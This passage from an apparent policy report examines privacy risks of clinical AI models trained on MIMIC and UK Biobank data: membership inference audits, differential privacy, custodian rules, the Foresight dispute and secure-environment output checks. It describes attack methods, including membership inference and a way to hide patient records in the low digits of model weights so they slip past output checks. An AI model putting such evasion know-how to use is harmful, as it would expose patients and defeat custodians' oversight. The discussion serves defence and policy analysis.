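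To test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned a general pattern, the team changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change made the diagnosis disappear, the model had probably memorised that patient. In the two cases the team describes in detail, the prediction was similar for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. Membership inference on 10,000 patients found no significant difference between those in the training set and the rest. Tonekaboni and colleagues still recommend extra caution for patients with rare diagnoses and for those over 85, about 5% of MIMIC, because leaked information about them would be easier to trace to a person.

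In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, an open model fine-tuned on MIMIC to answer questions about patients' records, and found a weak signal of which data it was trained on. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training set with 10,000 it had not seen, and the attack's AUC was 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen pairs, the attack correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. In a group with equal numbers of each, about 59% of the flagged pairs would be from the training set, compared with 50% if pairs were flagged at random.

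A real attacker would seldom know the exact wording of a training example, so the team repeated the attack with paraphrases. It worked just as well. (ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases, so text derived from MIMIC-IV presumably went to a hosted service, the practice PhysioNet restricts.)

These attacks were simple, and better ones exist. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested a more elaborate method on three small language models fine-tuned on two other medical datasets. At the same 1% rate of false accusations, it identified between 7% and 54% of members. On one model it identified 17%, compared with 4% for the simple loss test. If half the records tested were members, about 95% of the accusations at that 17% rate would be correct. Llemr's low score therefore doesn't show that a determined attacker would do equally badly.

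### The Osler audit

Few developers of medical models publish a privacy test along with the weights. Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, published one for two models that choose among fixed options, such as billing categories or levels of urgency. About 540,000 of the 1.53 million training rows (35%) came from MIMIC-IV.

Balachandran compared 2,000 MIMIC items used to train both models with 2,000 used to train neither. The second set came from later years, and medical practice and wording change over time, so an attack might only be detecting the date. Balachandran therefore ran the same attack on the models as they were before the MIMIC training and got an AUC of 0.54. After training, the AUC was 0.59 for the larger model and 0.56 for the smaller one. The increases of 0.047 and 0.025 were both under the limit of 0.05 that Balachandran had set in advance.

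The larger model narrowly passed, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase has an upper bound of 0.063. The limit was also a matter of judgement, since no standard defines a safe AUC.

In the extraction test, Balachandran gave the smaller model the openings of 300 discharge notes, and it never reproduced more than one word or word fragment in a row. Balachandran argues that extracting text from the larger model is impossible because it has no component for producing text. That is true of the model as released. Someone with the weights could try to train a new output layer, but there is no evidence that this would recover any notes.

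The low scores are plausible because the training run covered only about 15% of the rows. Balachandran kept all the MIMIC processing on local hardware and describes the audit as a limited check, not a formal guarantee.

### Differential privacy

An audit can only test the attacks its author thought of. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It compares two training runs, one with a certain patient's record and one without it, and requires that they be almost equally likely to produce any given model. For every possible set of resulting models:

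probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how far the probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, and is zero in the calculations below.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a patient was in the training data, then examines the model. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, which cannot exceed e^ε. Starting from even odds, the attacker's certainty is therefore at most:

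e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from an even chance | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to go from an even chance of being right to near certainty. Real attacks usually fall far short of this limit, so a model with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack, but the guarantee is too weak to ensure it.

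The same reasoning shows that an audit can put a lower limit on ε, but a failed attack never puts an upper limit on it. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the share of members an attack correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members could identify no more than 2.7% of members. If an attack identifies 17% of members at the same error rate, the model's ε must be at least 2.8, provided members and non-members are otherwise alike. For Llemr, the simple attack shows only that ε is at least 0.4.

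To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits how much any one example can change the weights at each training step and adds random noise. The developer must also decide what counts as one record. If each note counts as a record, a patient with eight notes has a guarantee of ε = 8 when the guarantee for each note is ε = 1. Many MIMIC patients have several notes, so a low ε calculated per note can make them seem better protected than they are.

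The noise reduces accuracy, especially for rare conditions. For example, to publish the number of patients with a diagnosis at ε = 0.1, a hospital could add noise that shifts the count by 10 on average. That error hardly matters if 10,000 patients have the diagnosis, but it is twice the true count if only five do. Training a model is harder still, because the developer adds noise at thousands of steps. Patients with rare diseases have the most to gain from the protection because their records are the easiest to recognise, but a model trained this way will predict least well for people like them.

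UK Biobank's Oversight Committee wants outside researchers to study differential privacy, among other measures. Nemecek and colleagues suggest it as a defence for clinical language models.

### Whether the custodians treat a model as data

In March 2025, the NIH told users of its controlled-access genetic data that it considers generative AI models trained on the data, including their weights, to be derivatives of the data. Researchers may train such models if the NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must give up the models when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project to keep using them.

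The NIH meant these terms to apply until it issued further guidance. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), it asked researchers how to prevent leaks from models without holding back innovation. The draft data policy that NIH (2025) published in December left the question open but raised a possible compromise for imputation servers, which fill in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference collection. A visitor uploads data and gets results back without receiving the collection. The NIH asked whether approved users should be allowed to run such servers if they protect them against attacks. A developer could similarly keep a clinical model's weights private and only answer queries, although some attacks need only the answers.

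PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks researchers to share derived models and datasets only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. Approved MIMIC users can therefore download each other's models, and they don't have to delete them when a project ends.

The guideline has an uncertain legal basis. PhysioNet published it as a news item, and none of the ten clauses in the data use agreement mentions models. The agreement forbids sharing access to the data, so PhysioNet would have to argue that a model gives access to them. That argument would be easy to make if the model reproduced discharge summaries, but hard if every known attack had failed. PhysioNet could avoid the argument by adding a sentence on models to the agreement.

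None of the nine recommendations that UK Biobank's Oversight Committee made after the attempted sale is specifically about trained models.

The main reason to treat a model as restricted data is that nobody can recall it once the developer posts the weights. Anyone can keep a copy and try every attack that researchers publish in the next 20 years. But most of what a model contains is general medical knowledge, and an attacker who extracted a passage from a MIMIC model would still have to work out whom it described. PhysioNet's approach seems a reasonable compromise, at least for models that generate text, but it is excessive for a simple risk score with a dozen weights estimated from 50,000 patients.

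### What researchers release

Lehman and colleagues noted in 2021 that people usually had to complete training to get access to the MIMIC hospital dataset, but that developers typically published the weights of models trained on it without this requirement. ClinicalBERT, released in 2019, was one example.

Researchers have continued to publicly release models trained on restricted records since PhysioNet published its guideline. Balachandran kept the training data private to comply with PhysioNet's agreements, but released both Osler models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Unless PhysioNet agreed to an exception, this does not follow the guideline. The audit makes this release more responsible than most, but the guideline does not exempt models that pass a test.

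The guideline also covers datasets. Du and colleagues put the data and code for their MIMIC-IV test of AI assistants on GitHub. The test has 324 simulated consultations, with reference answers drawn from the patients' records. If the public files include those answers, they contain findings from real hospital stays and, under the guideline, should be on PhysioNet.

Open release has benefits, however. Even Claude Opus 4.7, the most consistent model tested, met the stricter of the test's two standards throughout a consultation only 8% of the time in English. A hospital considering buying an AI assistant would want to know that, and should be able to run the test on newer models. To get the test through PhysioNet, the hospital's staff would first need credentialing and training.

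*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a disease-prediction model that uses UK Biobank records, was much more cautious. It analysed the individual records only within the approved research environment, and limits its release to code, templates, results of the analysis and aggregate figures that it has screened for privacy.

When a model's code is published without its weights, anyone with access to the data can still train the model again. Balachandran trained the smaller Osler model in 14 hours on a single graphics card. But retraining is unrealistic for most people if the model needs hundreds of cards.

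### The dispute over Foresight

The largest dispute of this kind concerns Foresight, a model that never left its secure environment. It predicts a patient's future medical events from past ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified NHS data from about 57 million people, roughly the population of England. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight used Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The team trained it in NHS England's own environment, so using Meta's model did not require sending Meta any records.

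NHS England paused a project to train an AI model on GP patients' records after family doctors objected, Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported. NHS England had collected the records for research on Covid-19, and a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that they were being used to train the model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the college, said GPs wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", according to RCGP (2025). The committee also called on NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office.

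In describing the project, NHS England mentions predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", which connects it to the original purpose. The connection is fairly loose, because almost any prediction made today about a patient's health concerns the period after the pandemic.

In a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), medConfidential (2025) argued that NHS England could not show it had followed its own procedures for approving the use of data for Foresight. The group found one line in a 2020 register of data uses, but pointed out that it did not describe the project, which began only in 2023. Outsiders have had little other information. When somebody requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the regulator withheld part of it (ICO, 2025).

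medConfidential went further in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), objecting that the researchers publicly claimed success although they had not asked for any results to be checked and released before the pause. The researchers may well have seen promising results on screen, but a public claim about how well a model works is itself a result. medConfidential also argues that very large models embed patient data in a way nobody can check, and that only findings should leave a secure environment. Its example of a finding is a large British trial's discovery that dexamethasone helped certain Covid-19 patients, which any doctor could read, question and apply.

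That rule is sensible for research into which treatments work, but it suits prediction less well, because a model that combines thousands of past events cannot usually be reduced to a sentence. The NHS could test such a model inside the environment, as medConfidential suggests, but would eventually have to run it on new patients' records somewhere.

Membership inference would reveal almost nothing about Foresight's patients, since nearly everyone in England is in the training data. Extracting records from the model would be a much greater danger, because they remain personal data. The doctors' complaint could succeed without evidence of a leak, because they object to what NHS England allowed researchers to do with the records. Even if the model were perfectly private, it could have been trained without permission.

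The case also shows that training is hard to undo. If a regulator finds that a project should not have had certain records, or a patient later opts out, the custodian can delete its copy of the records, but the model will still reflect them. The only certain remedy is to discard the model and train a new one without those records.

### Biased and harmful uses

A model can harm other people even if it reveals nothing about the patients in its training data. MIMIC's patients all attended one teaching hospital in Boston, and Balachandran warns, as do Du and colleagues, that results may not hold elsewhere. A model might underestimate the risk to patients in a rural clinic because doctors there order fewer tests and the model treats a missing test as a sign of good health.

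Further training on hospital records can also make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. Balachandran kept one type of question about artificial patient records out of the training data. Always choosing the most common answer to these questions would have scored 94%. The Osler models scored 36% and 25%, compared with 46% and 60% for the models they were built from. Balachandran states that neither Osler model is fit to make clinical decisions without supervision.

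PhysioNet's identity check and ethics course do little to prevent a model from working badly for some patients, because researchers complete them before the model exists. PhysioNet also does not review the finished model before somebody uses it.

The checks are no better at preventing deliberate misuse. An insurer could use a model like EHRMamba2 to estimate an applicant's chance of alcohol abuse from their medical history, even if the applicant's records were not in MIMIC. If the insurer refused everyone the model flagged, about four in ten of those people would have no such diagnosis, assuming the model performed as well as it did on MIMIC. PhysioNet's agreement forbids users to identify the patients in MIMIC, but it does not protect anyone else. Differential privacy would not help either, because it limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data, and the insurer would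 be using general patterns to judge someone new.

Sharing the model under MIMIC's agreement would at least make the insurer's use a breach, because users promise to use the data only for scientific research. But the same promise, which was meant to protect privacy, could also prevent a hospital from using the model to treat patients. Under an open licence such as Osler's, both the hospital and the insurer can use the model.

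Project review, as at UK Biobank and the NIH, can stop a harmful use if the applicant is honest and the harm is foreseeable. Review is less useful for a model that predicts many diseases, since the same weights could help a doctor plan treatment or an employer screen out people likely to become ill. The NIH's requirement to give up the model when a project ends prevents later misuse more reliably, but also rules out beneficial uses.

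Testing a finished model is better left to the hospitals that want to use it and to medical software regulators. PhysioNet could help them by asking anyone who submits a derived model to report its accuracy by age, sex, race and type of insurance. A hospital in another country could then compare those groups with its own patients before trying the model.

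## Analysis without copies: secure environments and output checks

Once someone has downloaded MIMIC, PhysioNet can do very little about what happens to the files. A secure environment instead keeps the records on a platform that the custodian controls, so that researchers take away only their results. This works only if someone checks that the files leaving the platform contain nothing else. UK Biobank's platform had no such check in April 2026, when sellers in China advertised volunteers' records.

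### From login to release

Suppose the doctoral student in Lisbon had to develop her kidney failure model in a typical secure environment. She would use a web browser, her password and a code from her phone to log in to a workspace, a virtual computer in the custodian's data centre or cloud account with her project's data and common research software. She could view the records but not save them to her laptop. Stricter environments also disable copying and pasting and give the workspace no internet access, so neither she nor a coding agent could send a discharge summary to an outside AI company.

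The platform logs when a researcher signs in and which files she opens or creates. Staff can use the log to spot odd behaviour or investigate incidents.

When she has a table for her thesis, she puts it in a special folder and requests its release, stating how many patients each number covers. A trained checker confirms that the file has no rows about individual patients, then checks whether someone could work out facts about a patient from the totals. Suppose the table shows 52 patients with kidney failure, including 30 who received one drug and 19 who received another, but the count for a third drug is hidden because it is small. A reader could find the hidden count, 3, by subtraction. In its guidance on publishing results, UK Biobank tells researchers to leave hidden counts out of the total, which would make it 49 here.

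Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal private information about a patient when compared. If a paper reports 212 cases of kidney failure among 1,204 patients, and a revised version drops one patient and reports 211 among 1,203, a reader who knows which patient the team dropped can tell that this patient had kidney failure. To catch this, the checker needs a record of everything the project has already released.

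If the checker is satisfied, the student receives the file. Otherwise she has to change the table and submit it again. She could still photograph her screen or copy out a few records by hand, but taking half a million records this way would be slow.

### How UK Biobank moved from downloads to a platform

Collins told volunteers that when UK Biobank first released its data in 2012, downloads were the only feasible way to share so much of it. UK Biobank considered this arrangement consistent with the Five Safes, counting the security terms in its contract as safe settings and its review of researchers' publications as safe outputs. The safe outputs claim was overstated, because reviewing a paper does not secure the data files its author still has.

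At first, UK Biobank let researchers download only the data they needed to answer a stated question. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data arrived, it began to allow larger datasets for exploratory work. By mid-2024 it had provided downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

UK Biobank built the platform mainly because its data had become too large to download. Sequencing the genomes of all 500,000 volunteers would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), so in 2019 Wellcome, a British medical charity, committed £20 million to a platform where researchers could analyse the data. UK Biobank specified a managed service with monitoring and support staff, hired DNAnexus, an American software company, and opened the platform to all its researchers in September 2021. At this stage the controls mostly governed who could log in, and researchers could still download nearly everything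 except the whole genomes, even from the platform.

In May 2024, UK Biobank decided to end most downloads. It marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable, and by August DNAnexus had applied the same mark to thousands of existing workspaces. The mark did not cover files that researchers created, because researchers needed to download their results. The sellers apparently exploited this gap by passing off altered records as results.

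UK Biobank knew its platform lacked an output check before the listings came to light in April 2026. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until the platform had one, although volunteers' hospital diagnoses were already there. In March 2026, medConfidential remarked that UK Biobank seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform satisfied the Five Safes.

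### Eighty checkers

UK Biobank plausibly estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. If 80 checkers each worked 1,500 hours a year and spent half an hour on each file, they could check 240,000 files a year. That is about eight for each of the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform, and a single paper with a few rounds of revision could easily need that many. At an assumed £50,000 a year for each checker, the service would cost £4 million a year.

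UK Biobank therefore wants software to do most of the checking. The system combines an airlock that holds outgoing files with an AI "decision engine" that assesses them. An outside consultancy began helping with the specification in March 2025, and UK Biobank started looking for suppliers in February 2026. UK Biobank wanted the system partly for security and partly because, according to Collins, output checking would allow it to gain the certification it needs to keep offering hospital records and to add GP records for the first time.

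If software could safely clear 95% of files, checking the rest would take about four people, instead of the 80 needed without it. But Collins describes the system as a world first, so nobody has used one on this scale. A dishonest user could also keep submitting slightly different versions of a file until the software let one through, so a person should review any account whose files are repeatedly refused.

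UK Biobank's first response to the breach was much simpler. In April, it told volunteers that it would strictly limit the size of files leaving the platform and monitor exports every day. But a file's size is a poor guide to whether it contains patient records. A table with a seven-digit code and a four-character diagnosis for each of 500,000 volunteers takes up about 6.5 megabytes. A legitimate file of genetic results, with 50 characters for each of ten million points in the genome, takes up about 500 megabytes. A limit low enough to block the table would also prevent most geneticists from doing their work.

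The Oversight Committee went further in its June report, saying that the platform would stay closed until it had an output check, probably a manual one at first. The executive summary gives early 2027 for the automated system, but an annex gives April to June 2027 for the decision engine. The later date seems more realistic. NHS England could then assess the platform for accreditation by the end of 2027.

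### The staged reopening

In July, Collins announced a compromise. Researchers would return in stages from September, but at first they would not be able to download anything, including their results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and the automated one by early 2027. The plan lets UK Biobank reopen without hiring 80 people, but researchers who finish an analysis can't yet put the results in a paper.

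Before the platform could reopen, outside experts also had to confirm that it was secure, and the government bodies that supply health records had to approve, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* UK Biobank was also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources. A researcher could use an uploaded program to disguise patient records, or an uploaded list of names and birth dates to look for people. The controls may inconvenience AI researchers, who often start from a model that somebody else has trained.

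On 14 September, a user asked on UK Biobank's forum whether researchers could at least continue their analyses without downloading results. In mid-November, Caixin reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. On 26 November, the University of Manchester described the dataset as "reopening" in its invitation to the December briefing, but did not say whether anyone had been able to log in yet. The briefing will cover what researchers can take off the platform.

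### OpenSAFELY and All of Us

OpenSAFELY goes further than UK Biobank by never showing researchers the records. A team at the University of Oxford and its partners created it in 2020 to study Covid-19. It covers the GP records of most people in England, which stay in the data centres of the two companies that supply most GP software. A researcher writes a program on an ordinary computer and tests it on dummy data. The platform then runs the program on the real records and produces summary tables and charts, which the researcher can view in a secure area. Two trained checkers review these outputs before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the programs people run.

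A borrowed password would be much less useful here than on UK Biobank's platform, because the borrower would see totals instead of individual patients' records. Researchers also can't accidentally publish those records along with their code, since they never have them.

The drawback is that researchers cannot see the data, which makes problems in it hard to fix. If a clinic has entered some patients' weights in pounds instead of kilograms, a MIMIC user may notice on opening the table, but an OpenSAFELY user has to suspect the error and write another program to look for it. The method suits studies that count events in coded records, such as deaths after an infection. It would be very awkward for developing a language model on discharge summaries, because researchers constantly need to read examples.

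All of Us is more like UK Biobank. Its researchers can see individual records on the programme's platform but must not remove them, or publish figures on groups of fewer than 20 people. Software monitors how much data leaves each workspace and can suspend a user who exports an unusual amount. All of Us mostly relies on researchers to check smaller exports themselves.

| | Who can see individual records | Where the analysis runs | How results leave |
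|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet (MIMIC) | Every approved user | The user's computer or a cloud service | The user decides |
| UK Biobank, August 2024 to April 2026 | Every registered researcher on a project | UK Biobank's platform, with some exemptions | The user downloads any file not marked as supplied data |
| All of Us | Every registered researcher | The programme's platform | The user downloads them, and software monitors the amount |
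| OpenSAFELY | Almost nobody outside the platform's staff | The GP software companies' data centres | Two people check them |

### Why trained models are hard to check

A checker can read a table in a few minutes, but a trained model may be a file of a hundred million numbers. The checker can't tell from any single number whether the model has memorised a patient's record.

Output checkers can easily identify privacy risks in some kinds of model and refuse to release them. A nearest-neighbour model makes each prediction by finding the most similar past patients, so the model file has to include their records. A support vector machine also stores some of its training examples. A decision tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, and a checker can look for groups with only one person in them. Neural networks, including all language models, are harder to check because patient data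 has no obvious location in them. The checker has to run simulated attacks like those in the Osler audit, which take expertise and computing power and can't guarantee that the model is safe to release.

A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model. Changing the last digits of a model's weights barely affects its predictions, so those digits can be used to store the records. At one byte per weight, a model with 100 million weights could hide 100 megabytes, about 15 times the size of the table with a diagnosis for every volunteer. An output check designed for tables would have little chance of finding the hidden data.

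In its report, the Oversight Committee says there is "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' data to reproduce the records. The committee wants UK Biobank to review this risk quickly as part of its wider study of re-identification, but gives no rule for which models may leave the platform in the meantime.

GRAIMATTER, a British project led from the University of Dundee, published detailed guidance in 2022 on releasing models from secure environments. It recommended that researchers say in their application that they hope to release a model, so that staff can plan the checks. It also recommended that they choose training methods that limit memorisation and test the finished model with simulated attacks. The project produced software for running these attacks. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal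 data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, so staff checking a model before release still have no numerical threshold to apply.

Until there is an accepted test, the safest option is to leave the model in the secure environment and let other approved researchers use it there. That would satisfy a colleague who wants to check the student's work, but not a hospital that wants to use the model on its own patients.

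### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is making secure environments compulsory for much of its health research. The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, requires each member state to set up a body that decides who may use health records for research and other approved purposes. Hospitals and other organisations that hold records will have to supply them for projects with a permit.

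Permit holders will have to analyse individual records in a secure environment. The national body must check their download requests and release only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics. The environment must keep access logs for at least a year. Someone who takes personal data out, or tries to identify a patient, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

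The rules take effect in stages:

- By March 2027, the European Commission has to set the technical requirements for the environments.
- From March 2029, most of the rules on research use apply.
- From March 2031, they also cover genetic data, clinical trials and some other kinds of data.

The student in Lisbon could then apply for records from Portuguese hospitals and learn more about Portuguese patients than she could from MIMIC. Patients will be able to opt out, which MIMIC's patients could not do. The regulation allows separate agreements between institutions, so it does not forbid a European equivalent of MIMIC. But a hospital that already has to supply its records through a national environment will have less reason to prepare a public copy.

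Whether a model trained in one of these environments can be exported will depend on whether its weights count as personal data under the Data Protection Board's test. Thousands of projects may need an answer after 2029.

### Oversight after approval

Inoue calls for oversight to continue after approval, but this is hard when researchers download the data, because PhysioNet cannot monitor files on thousands of private computers. On a platform, a custodian can see who is using the data and revoke a suspicious user's access within minutes. If a volunteer withdraws from the study, the custodian can also remove their data from every project at once, without asking 700 institutions whether they have deleted their copies.

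UK Biobank had some of these tools before the breach, including DNAnexus's monitoring, but still learned of the listings from an email. Convenience can also weaken oversight. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, DNAnexus recommended that everyone on the same research application share one workspace to make data and tools easier to reuse. Somebody who borrows one person's account may therefore find the whole team's files.

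Continuous oversight therefore needs staff who read the logs and have the authority to act on them. The Oversight Committee recommended a dedicated security team for UK Biobank. medConfidential, one of UK Biobank's sharpest critics, supports well-run secure environments because they let researchers attempt ambitious work without breaking promises to patients.

### What closed platforms cost researchers

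Researchers on a cloud platform usually pay for computing by the hour. At an assumed £2 an hour for a graphics card, the 14 hours it took to train the smaller Osler model would cost £28. But researchers usually train a model many times, and 100 runs would cost £2,800. Someone who already has a suitable card pays only for electricity. DNAnexus also warned in its FAQ that it could delete inactive or unfunded projects, which is a particular danger for a student between grants.

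A secure environment may also lack the tools researchers need. UK Biobank's platform began with genetics, and when it became the default in 2024, imaging researchers around the world objected that it lacked the software they needed. UK Biobank responded by letting some projects keep downloading data. It also acknowledged in its report that some other kinds of very large computation did not fit the platform. Training a large model on millions of images takes many graphics cards working together for weeks, and a university that already owns such a cluster cannot connect it to somebody else's closed system.

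A platform shutdown can also stop everyone's work at once, as UK Biobank's did in April, and the effects will outlast the shutdown. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027. Researchers whose applications were under review have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). UK Biobank did cover the cost of storage and interrupted computing jobs and extended researchers' computing credits by six months. By contrast, if PhysioNet closed, most current MIMIC users could keep using the files they have.

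### The case for downloads

Downloads make it easier to check other people's work. A researcher who doubts a paper based on MIMIC can get the same version of the data, run the published code and compare the results, even ten years later. This matters especially in AI, where teams compare their models on the same records. To check a paper based on UK Biobank's platform, a researcher needs an approved project and a budget, and the data may have changed because volunteers have withdrawn. But secure environments can be transparent in other ways. OpenSAFELY has a public log of the analyses each team ran, including ones left out of the paper, and PhysioNet has nothing similar.

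Downloads are also cheap for both researchers and PhysioNet. MIMIC-IV's tables fit on an ordinary laptop, so a student in Nairobi can work on them without a credit card or a reliable internet connection. For PhysioNet, distributing a file costs far less than running a computer for each user and paying someone to check the results. UK Biobank's estimate implies about one checker for every 360 researchers. If 10,000 people were actively using MIMIC and needed as much checking, PhysioNet, which already struggles to review applications on time, would need about 28 checkers.

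PhysioNet also has a good record. It has shared hospital data with very many people, and no case of a user identifying a MIMIC patient against their will appears to have become public. This is only moderate evidence, for the same reasons as at UK Biobank, and PhysioNet can see even less of what its users do. But MIMIC's shifted dates make it harder to search for a known person, so a leaked copy would probably do less harm than one of UK Biobank's data.

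The best choice therefore depends on the dataset. UK Biobank was right to stop downloads, because its records contain real dates, it keeps adding to them, and it has the income to run a platform. Downloads still seem reasonable for MIMIC's tables of laboratory results and drug doses. The discharge summaries are a harder case, because free text is so difficult to de-identify. PhysioNet could offer these notes only in a secure environment and keep the tables downloadable. Fewer people would then need the platform, so it could run with fewer checkers. However, the change would most affect researchers training language models on the notes, and nobody yet knows how to check those models as outputs.
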